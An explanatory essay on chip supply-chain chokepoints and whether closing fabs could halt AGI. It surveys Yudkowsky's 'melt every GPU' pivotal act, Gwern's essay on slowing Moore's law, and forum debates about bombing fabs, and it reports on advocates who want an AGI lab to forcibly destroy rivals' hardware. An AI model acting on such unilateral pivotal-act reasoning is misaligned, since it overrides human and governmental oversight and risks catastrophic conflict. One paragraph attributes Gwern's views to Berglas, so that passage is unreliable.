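# Semiconductor chokepoints as targets for stopping AGI development

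## Why a few factories might matter more than millions of chips

A semiconductor chokepoint is a step in chipmaking that only a few companies can perform, so closing or controlling it affects everyone who needs the chips. Advanced AI depends on several of these steps. Developers train and run their most capable systems on very large numbers of specialized chips. Nearly all of those chips need machines from one Dutch company, factories that mostly belong to one Taiwanese company, and memory from three others.

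Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers expect that an AGI with goals its builders did not intend could kill everyone, and a few of them have asked whether the small number of chip suppliers offers a way to stop AGI or delay it for a long time. A government can close a chokepoint without force by ordering a factory to stop, refusing an export license or signing a treaty. An earthquake, or a blockade imposed for other reasons, could have much the same effect.

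Chip factories appeal as targets mostly because there are far fewer of them than there are chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that by the end of 2025 chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined power of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Anyone who wanted to remove those chips would first have to find them. Very few companies can make new ones, and only one company can carry out one of the steps. People disagree about whether this actually makes AGI easier to stop.

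### The benchmark of melting every GPU

The terms "pivotal act" and "pivotal process" come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A pivotal act is a single deliberate action, usually by one group, that ends the period in which anyone might build a catastrophic AI. In a pivotal process, many actors reach the same outcome over time through persuasion, law or agreement. Andrew Critch favors pivotal processes and argues that merely intending a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous.

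*Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, sets a deliberately high threshold for the term. Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market meets it. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, with red ones good and black ones fatal. A card that turned most of the remaining aces red would be pivotal, but one that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would not. Closing chip factories falls between the two. Somebody can rebuild a factory, but a ten-year delay is much more than a 1 percent slowdown. The entry also counts preventing all hostile superintelligences as pivotal, even if the prevention is temporary, so a delay can qualify if it lasts long enough for people to do something decisive with it.

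The best-known example of a pivotal act involves GPUs, or graphics processing units, the type of chip that became the standard hardware for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has for years talked about melting or burning all of them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes an AGI that would release nanomachines to find and destroy every GPU on Earth. He does not propose that anyone do this, and he has called it unrealistic because making nanomachines that can roam the open environment without doing harm would be a harder alignment problem than the easiest pivotal act he can think of. He uses the example as "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" needed to stop everybody else from destroying the world within months or a few years.

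*AGI Ruin* argues that no AI can be both strong enough to stop every other AGI project and weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. Yudkowsky adds that if people could stop those projects without an AGI, they would not need to wait for one. Chokepoints challenge this argument because governments already have the power to shut factories, and if nobody could make more GPUs, it might not be necessary to find every existing one. But Yudkowsky also writes that restraint by powerful actors only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth, and control over chip factories covers only the hardware.

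### From design to data center

Most companies that design AI chips own no factories. Nvidia, in California, holds about 70 percent of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play* (May 2026). Its main rivals, apart from China's Huawei, are also American. They include AMD and, increasingly, Nvidia's own customers Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which design chips for their own workloads. Analysts expect servers with custom chips to make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. Designers everywhere rely on specialized software, over which the United States and its partners hold a monopoly, as Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) of the research firm Rhodium Group note in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Even so, design is the least convincing chokepoint in the supply chain, because the number of designers is growing and a finished design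 is a file that can be copied.

To print the finest patterns of a chip design onto silicon, manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ASML buys the mirrors for these machines from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT.

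Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography can partly substitute for EUV by using repeated exposures to make finer features, at higher cost. Chinese manufacturers rely on it because export controls keep them from getting EUV machines. A factory also needs machines to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead that market, but they dominate it less than ASML dominates EUV. Goujon and colleagues report that foreign companies still have about three quarters of the equipment market in China, but that the local firm Naura overtook both KLA and Tokyo Electron there in late 2025 to become the third-largest supplier of tools other than lithography.

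The machines go into fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that runs fabs for other companies' designs. The largest by far is TSMC, in Taiwan, which took a record 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Taipei research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). TrendForce ranked South Korea's Samsung second, with 5.9 percent, and China's SMIC third, with 5.4 percent (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026).

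Those figures probably understate how much AI depends on TSMC, because they include revenue from cheap, older chips that many companies can make. The best AI chips come from leading-edge fabs, which use the newest manufacturing processes in volume production, or from fabs one step behind. The industry labels these processes in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity at 3 and 5 nanometers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components*. Goujon and colleagues report that TSMC's working capacity below 7 nanometers is more than 11 times what the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC have at 7. Most of TSMC's leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan, though it has begun production in Arizona. The Chinese capacity is small, but it forms a second supply chain that an order to TSMC would not affect.

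A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips, right beside it. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make almost all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Jie (2026) reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding).

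The ranking of the three HBM makers changes quickly. SK Hynix had 64 percent a year earlier, and Samsung had only 21 percent in the previous quarter. By October 2026 the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had taken the lead, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue in the third quarter against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). The lead is uncertain because Bernstein used regional export statistics rather than company accounts. For a chokepoint, the ranking matters less than the number of companies, which has stayed at three. The most likely fourth is ChangXin Memory Technologies in China, which aimed to mass-produce an older generation of HBM in 2026, though Goujon and colleagues call its ability to do so unproven. Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. By the end of 2025 it made up 63 percent of spending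 on components, against 13 or 14 percent for the processor, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*.

TSMC then joins the processor to its memory using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries dense, short wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough for modern AI chips. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, and packaging was the tightest bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025.

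AI also uses a far larger share of packaging and memory than of fab output. *Advanced Packaging*, from The Machine Behind AI, cites Epoch AI's finding that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only 12 percent of its advanced processor production. Most of what an advanced fab makes goes into phones, computers and other products, so closing such fabs to stop AI would mostly disrupt the supply of those products.

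Finished chips go into data centers, where they supply AI compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google owned the most, largely in chips it designed itself, as Epoch AI's *Google custom TPUs AI compute* shows. An older Epoch AI estimate, cited by Goujon and colleagues, put 75 percent of AI compute in the United States and 15 percent in China in April 2025. The ownership data miss some buyers, so the five companies' true share may differ.

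### Three levels of intervention

Someone who wants to use the semiconductor supply chain to stop AGI development can target the chips already in use, the factories that make chips, or the companies that make the factories' machines. There are fewer targets at each step upstream, but acting on them takes longer to have any effect and leaves more computing power in the world.

Acting against chips already in use would have an immediate effect. It is also less daunting than finding every GPU on Earth, because the chips that matter most are concentrated in large data centers. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of chips, each drawing about as much power as an average American home, and the If Anyone Builds It team argues that governments could locate these sites by satellite and by their power lines. But many owners in many countries would have to comply, and fabs would keep making replacements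 quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, sales have grown so fast that chips shipped in the last two years would account for a large majority of all AI compute even if no chip ever wore out.

The relevant fabs belong to only a few companies, including TSMC, Samsung, SMIC and the three memory makers. Closing those fabs would stop the supply of replacement chips but leave existing AI chips usable. Usable compute would even rise for a while, because chips take time to go from sale to operation; Epoch AI assumes a lag of about three months. One level further up the supply chain, ASML makes EUV machines for fabs. If it stopped delivering them, the fabs could keep making chips with the machines they already had, for a time that would depend partly on whether ASML kept servicing them.

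Let S be the compute installed today and F the amount that fabs add each year, and assume for simplicity that chips never wear out and that F stays constant. Removing all the chips but leaving the fabs would cut AI compute to zero, and it would grow back to F × t after t years. Closing the fabs but leaving the chips would hold compute at S for as long as the closure lasted. Stopping only the makers of chipmaking machines would still let compute grow to S + F × t, and would prevent only the extra growth that new machines would have brought.

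Chips shipped in the last two years make up most of the existing stock, so closing the fabs would take about two years to reduce compute by as much as removing the existing chips. Removing chips would therefore work better in a short emergency, but over a decade, closing the fabs would leave the world with much less compute than a one-time removal would. Doing both would reduce compute more than either measure alone, but would require the effort of both.

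The algebra leaves out algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that reach the same AI capability with less compute. S may stay fixed while developers learn to do more with it. The If Anyone Builds It team therefore addresses research on algorithms separately from the making and use of chips, and proposes legal limits on publishing and experiments. No chokepoint in the chip industry directly restricts this research, though researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

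### Four questions for any closure

Plans to close a chokepoint can sound alike but stop different things. One might end EUV sales, another might end all leading-edge production, and the narrowest would end only the production of AI chips. The If Anyone Builds It team thinks fabs could feasibly keep making phone chips while inspectors check that they make no AI chips, which would spare most of the output of advanced fabs. But this approach would require permanent supervision, whereas an empty factory would need little.

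No single country controls the chip supply chain. Goujon and colleagues score countries from 0 to 4 on their market shares in chip-making equipment, materials and fabrication, giving the United States 0.7, its partners together 2.5 and China 0.6. The United States has great influence over the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies in the chain, but a plan that needs several governments to agree is closer to a pivotal process than to a pivotal act. China also has chokepoints of its own. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, and Goujon and colleagues expect it could answer new restrictions by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets that chip equipment makers need.

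The If Anyone Builds It team estimates that replicating the supply chain would take more than a decade, even for technologically advanced countries, though it describes its ideas as first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative. The estimate is for a newcomer without the incumbents' experience, so it is a poor guide to how long an existing company would need to restart production. A company that lost its factories but kept its engineers, suppliers and records would have a head start, and one that closed under a treaty, with its machines still in place, could resume sooner still.

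Shutting every fab on Earth could have only a slight effect, because developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could still multiply their compute several times over by buying or renting existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that these three companies together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million in operation worldwide.

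## Gwern's 2012 essay on slowing Moore's law

The idea of stopping AI by limiting chip production is older than the AI chip industry. Anthony Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, proposed making it illegal to build faster computers. He expected that a computer as good at programming as people would repeatedly improve its own program and soon become far more intelligent than its makers. He thought a ban on the software was hopeless, because once the field got close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could finish the program. Powerful chips, by contrast, require large investments, very complex machinery and many kinds of specialists.

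Berglas took nuclear fuel as his precedent. Anyone who has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium can build an atomic bomb fairly easily, but making the material is much harder, so governments control it. He thought similar controls on chips might delay disaster by a few decades or centuries.

Gwern also recognized that existing computers might already be powerful enough for AGI. Desktop computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and he estimated that this task uses well over 0.01 percent of the human brain. By that crude measure, a machine 10,000 times faster than a desktop would match the whole brain, and engineers could soon build one. So he thought governments would ideally destroy existing processors as well as limit new ones. He suggested that 10 megahertz and one megabyte of memory, about what a desktop had in 1990, would be enough for almost everything except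 high-definition games.

Berglas later gave up the proposal. Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) quotes a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, according to which Berglas no longer believed that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

### An argument about brain emulation

The independent writer Gwern arrived at a similar idea before reading Berglas and worked it out in far more detail. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the term loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing. Gwern argues that the pace of this progress affects what software people can create, including AI. A few companies make the chips in a few places, and economies of scale will keep the industry concentrated. A government or coalition that could regulate those places could therefore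 slow progress in computing.

The essay's main target was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. Gwern cites estimates that this would take between 10^18 and 10^43 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the simulation needs. Supercomputers were expected to reach the lower figure by 2019 and the higher one by 2111. AGI written from scratch might need as much computing power, or far less if programmers found efficient algorithms that evolution had not produced. Slower hardware progress would therefore make AGI written from scratch more likely to arrive before brain emulation.

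Some people in 2012 wanted that order because they regarded emulated minds as untrustworthy and dangerous, while others preferred the opposite. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists conditions under which promoting emulation would be better, including pessimism about whether people can solve the problem of controlling AI. Gwern took no side, and wrote that slower economic growth would itself cause deaths and that the policy still lacked a solid case. For the essay, Gwern assumed such a case and examined whether the policy would work.

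Taken literally, the essay describes a way to help AGI arrive before brain emulation. It has become relevant to stopping AGI because AI now depends so heavily on chips that AGI may need the kind of hardware Gwern expected emulation to need. Gwern (2013) said on Hacker News that the passage on brain emulation took up about 100 of the essay's 7,900 words, and that an Intel shareholder's worries would have motivated the essay equally well.

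The essay's industrial analysis applies to AGI, but its conclusion applies less well. An emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, so it probably needs some minimum amount of hardware, however clever the programming. Nobody knows of such a minimum for AGI, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the hardware required.

Slowing Moore's law is also a weaker measure than closing fabs. Gwern writes that manufacturers could still cut costs somewhat before prices leveled off if all research stopped, whereas the research would be useless without fabs, because people could make chips only by hand in small, expensive batches. If research stopped but fabs stayed open, a developer who could not buy better chips could still buy more of them.

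### Why the industry stays concentrated

Gwern argues that chipmakers would not respond to government interference by switching to many small plants, because the advantage of size is too great. Almost any product gets cheaper and better as its manufacturer's total output grows, a pattern that researchers have documented in about 60 technologies. For example, the engineers who built an early computer at Princeton found that mass-produced vacuum tubes were often more reliable than premium ones sold for long life. Cheap labor also does little to spread the industry, since wages made up less than 10 percent of costs in the newer American fabs of the early 2000s. If regulation did push companies into smaller plants, chips would become more expensive and progress would slow, so the regulators would still achieve their goal.

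Nobody had tried to stop Moore's law by 2012, so the fact that it had held for more than half a century does not show that it cannot be stopped. Gwern points out that governments had subsidized chip research throughout, and that no major war had struck the countries important to the chip industry. States have abandoned useful technologies before. Ming China ended its great sea voyages, and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms.

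Chipmaking has since become more concentrated, as the essay predicted. In a 2012 count that Gwern reproduces, 20 manufacturers made chips at 130 nanometers, an old process, but only five made them at 22 or 20 nanometers. TSMC now dominates the newest processes. Analysts who expected high costs to end progress were less accurate. Len Jelinek of the research firm iSuppli had predicted that from 2014, with circuits at about 20 nanometers, new chipmaking tools would be too expensive for volume production.

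The essay's forecast of fab costs was too high. Gwern lists the price of a new fab as $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. He thought it might exceed $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s, more than three times the cost of the Manhattan Project. One commentator quoted in the essay estimated that costs double every three years, which would have raised them from $5 billion in 2010 to $320 billion in 2028. Gwern later added a figure of over $32 billion for TSMC's planned 2028 generation.

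The essay's figures for 1998 to 2010 imply that the cost of a fab doubled about every seven years, and the 2028 figure fits that pace closely. At that rate, a fab would cost $100 billion around 2040, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover plants of different sizes. Still, rising costs have reduced the number of manufacturers without making new fabs unaffordable.

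### Three accidents

Gwern uses accidents to estimate what a deliberate restriction might do. On July 4, 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, killed one person and cut off about 60 percent of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in chip packaging. The average spot price of computer memory rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. A graph of memory prices shows a plateau from about 1993 to 1997, which Gwern tentatively links to the accident.

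Reports from the time describe less of a shortage. Tech Monitor attributed the price rises to panic, since the other resin suppliers were running well below capacity and the big computer makers had large inventories. Analyst Jim Handy, in an account published in StorageNewsletter, wrote that the explosion had worsened a memory shortage that was already developing. That shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but Handy attributed its length to other causes. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he added that the industry had identified abundant alternatives to the resin within a week.

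Finding an alternative is easier than getting enough of it. A month after the explosion, Tech Monitor reported that Sumitomo was having trouble finding a new source and that most companies had only one or two months' supply. But the plant resumed production before the end of the year, and the American industry association said the shortage had been averted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. Chip production had continued even though the world lost more than half its supply of an important material for over four months. Resin is therefore a poor model for EUV machines, which have no second supplier with spare capacity.

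The 1993 prices also show that a partial shortage hurts small buyers more than large ones. Large companies such as IBM and Apple bought memory under long-term contracts, and an analyst quoted by Gwern expected the shock to cost them about $30 per computer. Small companies that bought on the spot market faced $100 to $150. The leading AI developers and their cloud providers are among the world's largest chip buyers, so a partial disruption would probably affect them last.

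In December 2010, a voltage drop interrupted power for 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba plant in Japan that made flash memory, the type used in phones. The plant took two days to fully recover. Gwern takes this as evidence that "progress is fragile" and reports a loss of 20 percent of the plant's quarterly output and 7.5 percent of the world's. Those were upper estimates for about the next two months, and 7.5 percent of two months' supply is less than five days of world production. Michael Yang, the iSuppli analyst behind the 7.5 percent figure, said that "the impact for the year is nothing," though another analyst expected a loss of 3 to 5 percent of the 2011 supply.

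The Thai floods of October 2011 did more lasting harm. They struck the center of a region with a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing, and shipments took until September 2012 to recover. Hard drives had followed Kryder's law, which Gwern states as the price of storage halving every 12 months. In March 2011, Gwern bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51. A year later, an equivalent drive should have cost about $25 but cost $100. From this gap, Gwern estimated that the floods had set progress back by two years.

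Gwern then made four public predictions, starting from the August 2012 price of 20 gigabytes per dollar and assuming that the old rate of improvement would resume without making up for the lost progress. All four were too optimistic.

| Date | Predicted gigabytes per dollar | Actual gigabytes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30 |
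| August 2014 | 79 | 33 |

Some of the slowdown might have come without the floods, so the table does not prove that a disruption does even more damage than expected. The factories had recovered their volume before the first prediction came due, so the floods cannot easily explain why prices then fell so slowly for two more years. Gwern suggests that mergers, which left only three manufacturers, had weakened competition. Backblaze, an online backup company that buys many drives, wondered whether the shift from desktop computers to tablets also contributed. In Backblaze's purchases, the cost of storage fell 45 percent between January 2009 and January 2011, but only 26 percent between January 2015 and January 2017.

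Even the floods, the worst of the three accidents, did not stop production worldwide. Customers paid more and waited longer, and the manufacturers repaired their plants as fast as they could. If a government closed plants and meant to keep them closed, there would be no such rush to reopen them. The accidents therefore provide little evidence of how long a deliberate closure could last, though they show that a brief one would achieve almost nothing.

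### What states could do and small groups could not

Gwern thinks that only a state or a group of states could hold back the semiconductor industry. Guarding a fab against a small group costs little compared with building it. Terrorist groups rarely achieve their aims, and one that wanted only to keep computers from getting faster could offer recruits nothing beyond keeping the world as it is. Even a successful attack would do only local damage, and companies would rebuild and expand their other plants, so the delay would last years rather than decades. Gwern also expects that the people most willing to use violence would be those who had overestimated the danger most, which is a serious problem for any pivotal act by a small group, whatever its method.

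A state can withdraw research subsidies, regulate production, impose penalties, and press other states to do the same. It would have little trouble finding the plants. Small laboratories can produce illegal drugs from century-old recipes, but Intel expected one of its fabs to take about 10.5 million hours of labor to build. If this is right, large governments already have the powers needed to slow chip progress, and these are far weaker than the powers of the AGI that Yudkowsky imagined hunting down every GPU. Slowing progress would also achieve much less, since every existing chip would go on working.

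Like Berglas, Gwern looks to nuclear weapons for a precedent, but compares fabs with the weapons themselves. In the early Cold War, many people thought nuclear weapons would inevitably spread. John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1964. Gwern counted eight in 2012, and several other countries had given up weapons or programs. The newcomers' bombs were crude by American and Russian standards, partly because much of the skill is tacit, which means engineers learn it by practice and not from documents.

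Gwern argues that stopping Moore's law should be easier still, because a country that wanted to continue it would have to keep improving on the best technology in the world. In the nuclear equivalent, North Korea would have to double the power of its bombs every 18 months, and within a couple of decades it would be designing weapons larger than any the United States or Russia had ever built. Gwern concludes that governments can suppress the most advanced technology more easily than older, simpler technology.

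That conclusion is less useful for stopping AGI than for slowing Moore's law. A country with older fabs could not advance the state of the art, but it could make large numbers of weaker chips and train AI on those. A halt to chip progress would also require the leading countries to give up their own advances, whereas the nuclear powers kept their own arsenals while restricting everyone else's. And chips are far more useful to the civilian economy than anything the nuclear treaties restricted.

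Gwern also uses the same history to predict "with ~100% confidence" that no one will ever mount a conventional military attack on chip fabs to delay AGI. In the late 1940s, the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not. Some Americans proposed a preventive strike, an ultimatum or a world government with sole control of the bomb, but the country chose an arms race, even though the case for acting then was much clearer than the case against AGI.

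The historical comparison is better evidence for a low probability than for near-certainty. States have used force against the nuclear programs of weaker countries, and Gwern quotes Steven Pinker crediting an Israeli air strike with helping to end one. The forecast also does not cover regulation, export controls, or a war over Taiwan that closed fabs for reasons unrelated to AI, and Gwern considered a war involving China perfectly plausible.

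### China's part in any agreement

If force is ruled out, a global limit on chip progress depends on agreement, and Gwern thought China very unlikely to agree. The Chinese government depended on economic growth for its legitimacy, and large companies would defend their investments. Officials saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against China, and felt entitled to develop as the West had. Gwern expected some of these attitudes to soften before 2040.

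In 2012, this was mainly a problem for the future, because all the most advanced fabs appeared to be in the United States or allied countries. Gwern cites a Chinese chip designer who expected that matching Intel would take until about 2031. By 2026, Chinese manufacturers were still far behind TSMC and would have to advance very quickly to reach parity by 2031. Even without parity, China's fabs would matter, because an agreement that excluded China would leave them free to supply AI developers.

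The United States and its allies eventually used their position in the supply chain to withhold advanced chipmaking machines from China, but they kept improving their own chips instead of imposing the global limit that Gwern had considered. The nuclear powers had similarly restricted other countries while building up their own arsenals.

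## The 2022 debate on closing fabs without any AGI

In 2022, a reader commenting on *AGI Ruin* on the forum LessWrong challenged Yudkowsky's claim that only a dangerously powerful AGI could stop the others. The reader asked whether bombing all sufficiently advanced chip fabs was a pivotal act that the US government could carry out right away, without any AGI. Gwern had asked how states could slow chip progress, but had not called doing so a pivotal act.

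The reader admitted that closing fabs might not make anyone safe if existing hardware was already sufficient for AGI. But the reader thought that it plausibly was not, and that ending hardware progress would delay AGI a lot either way. The assumption that existing hardware is insufficient is weaker now than in 2022, because developers have many times more chips.

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot simply solve the problem today because they face opponents "on roughly the same level" as themselves. That is true of one AI company trying to stop the others, and of the United States facing China, but not of a government facing a chipmaker on its own territory, because the chipmaker has to obey the law. Most of the difficulties in the exchange that followed come from the case of the United States and China.

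### Whether anyone could do it, and whether it would help

Another forum member answered that the proposal was "sort of" a pivotal act. This member had become fairly optimistic about pivotal acts that need no AI, but asked whether anyone could actually carry this one out and whether it would leave the world better off.

On accessibility, the respondent asked what would have to change before the US government would carry out such strikes, and how it would keep its legitimacy afterward. Other great powers might agree to the plan, but if they did not, the United States might start a world war at tremendous human cost. The strikes might also drive chipmaking into secrecy without stopping it.

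The respondent also asked how the government would remain able to continue the policy. Companies and states would start rebuilding at once, because the demand for chips and the knowledge of how to make them would survive. A government that wanted a lasting halt would have to prevent rebuilding at home and abroad for as long as the danger lasted, so the policy would have to survive several elections.

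Whether a temporary closure would be worth so much depends partly on how soon AGI would otherwise arrive. Ten extra years is five times the remaining time for someone who expects AGI in two years, and twenty times for someone who expects it in six months. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 would gain proportionally much less from the same delay, though the closure would do the same harm.

The respondent first questioned the benefit by pointing to *Dune*, a science fiction series in which humanity has outlawed computers but still travels between the stars, largely through unexplained powers. Real people would lack those powers, and without strong computers they might be unable to deflect an asteroid, cure aging or work out how to align an AI. The respondent guessed that 2010s hardware would be enough to protect the planet, and that 2020s or 2030s hardware might also be safe to keep. The respondent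 therefore thought that many ways of slowing hardware would improve matters, and that people should try to achieve them by legitimate means.

But the respondent had no plan for using years of limited hardware to make progress on alignment. Many researchers expect alignment to get easier as AI becomes more capable, because they will have more relevant systems to study. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside AI systems, may not have had the right kind of system to study before the transformer, the design behind modern language models. More capable AI also makes people more willing to take the danger seriously, but it makes dangerous projects easier too. The respondent thought the net effect of further progress was probably bad.

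This objection is stronger against destroying chips than against closing fabs. If every GPU melted, alignment researchers would lose the systems they study. If only the fabs closed, they could keep training and examining models on existing chips, and would miss only the phenomena that appear in larger systems. But other developers could use the same chips to get closer to AGI, so the extra years would help only if safety research moved faster than AGI development.

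The original reader replied that burning all GPUs would do no better on any of these questions. It would be more accessible only if building an aligned AGI were easier than convincing the US government that AI threatens human survival, which the reader found implausible. The reader argued that a few decision-makers in the American and Chinese governments, perhaps with some chip and software companies, could negotiate a hardware slowdown if they were truly convinced of the threat. The reader wrote that these decision-makers were not convinced, and was not convinced either.

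The exchange ended with the reader concluding that negotiation and regulation, somewhat like nuclear non-proliferation, would be "a lot better" than attacking fabs. The reader also dismissed the worry about secret production because cutting-edge fabs are so expensive.

The cost argument is convincing for criminals, companies and small states, which could hardly hide a project that costs tens of billions of dollars and needs machines from ASML. It is less convincing for a large state with older equipment. China already makes AI chips without EUV, and a government that rejected a ban could openly build fabs that do the same. An agreement is therefore more likely to fail because a major power refuses to join or withdraws than because someone has hidden a leading-edge fab.

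### The capability each option needs

Melting every GPU, as Yudkowsky imagined, takes an AGI able to invent nanomachines and a way of making that AGI reliably do what its operators want, and nobody has either. *AGI Ruin* points out that the operators could not learn from a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. Closing fabs needs inspectors, courts, export licenses and, at the extreme, ordinary armed forces, all of which large states have.

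A reader of Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could create an aligned superintelligence alone in a basement would need no political ability, and a ruler who already controlled the whole world would need no special technology. Neither case is plausible, so any realistic plan needs some of both, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other.

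By this measure, melting GPUs depends almost entirely on technical ability, while a treaty on fabs depends almost entirely on political ability. A single government could attack other countries' fabs with no new technology and less consent than a treaty requires, but it would risk a war. Closing fabs takes so much less technical ability than melting GPUs that any of the great powers could do it today, at least on its own territory. None has decided to, and the other governments whose fabs would otherwise keep running have not agreed to close them.

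Political obstacles can be just as hard to overcome as technical ones, but the plan to melt GPUs faces them too. Another commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* said they had never understood what the successful AGI team would do next, since every government on Earth would now see it as an enemy. The team would have to win those governments over or be strong enough to resist them. Yudkowsky has conceded that he does not know how to solve this social problem even if somebody solves alignment. He expects neither the owners of the big AI companies nor their governments to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act.

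Closing fabs avoids trusting an AGI with a dangerous task, but it accomplishes less than the machines Yudkowsky imagined, which would remove the existing chips and, if they stayed active, keep anyone from replacing them.

### Ordinary processors and surviving knowledge

Some forum members doubted that losing every GPU would stop AGI, because developers could turn to CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most computers. Engineers can remove many of the connections in a trained neural network and then run it on CPUs with little loss of accuracy. In 2022, models that had been state of the art less than ten years earlier could already run this way.

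Running a finished model is much easier than training a new one. Somebody has to train the large network before trimming it, and CPUs are far worse than GPUs at training. One forum member estimated the resulting delay by assuming that a GPU is 20 times better than a CPU for this work and that the computation needed to reach a given AI result halves every 16 months. Four halvings would reduce it by a factor of 16 and five by a factor of 32, so CPU users would need about five halvings, or nearly seven years, to do what GPU users could do at the start.

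The delay could be longer. The 16-month halving time comes from a period when researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on GPUs. With only CPUs, they would run fewer experiments and find improvements more slowly, so the same forum member expected the catch-up to take decades. If the compute required instead halved every eight months, even on CPUs, the delay would be only about three years. The calculation shows that CPUs are a poor substitute for GPUs, but it does not rule out that they could eventually be enough.

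How much this objection matters depends on which fabs close. The best CPUs come from the same kinds of leading-edge fabs as AI chips, so closing those fabs completely would stop the supply of both. If governments let them keep making CPUs and banned only AI chips, designers would have a strong incentive to make CPUs better at AI, or to make an AI chip that met the legal definition of a CPU. This narrower ban would do far less economic damage, but governments would have to keep updating the rules.

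A more general problem is that closing fabs would not erase chip designs, published research or what several hundred thousand workers remember. A country that wanted to restart would have to rebuild factories, but not rediscover how chips work. Forum members disagreed about how long such knowledge lasts. Some expected the world to rebuild within a generation and end up in the same position, but with better algorithms. Others replied that people can lose a technology when nobody practices it.

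Both can be right at different times. In the first years after a closure, experienced engineers would be available and could restart production quickly if their governments let them. After several decades, many would have retired or died, and their successors would have to relearn much by trial and error. A closure would become harder to reverse the longer it lasted, but it would first have to survive the early years, when reversing it was easiest.

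### Critch's case for pivotal processes

Critch published two posts in 2022 that bear on who should carry out any such closure. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he describes people in and around effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good) saying that an AI lab should melt all the chip fabs as soon as it had AGI. When pressed, some said they were joking. But Critch had also met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AGI companies to shut down their rivals by force.

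He reconstructs their argument in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction if its makers do not align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would say "the world" lets other projects continue, since stopping them is not one group's job. He rejects the third because it does not follow from the others. A company close to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to act alone, by force and at the last minute.

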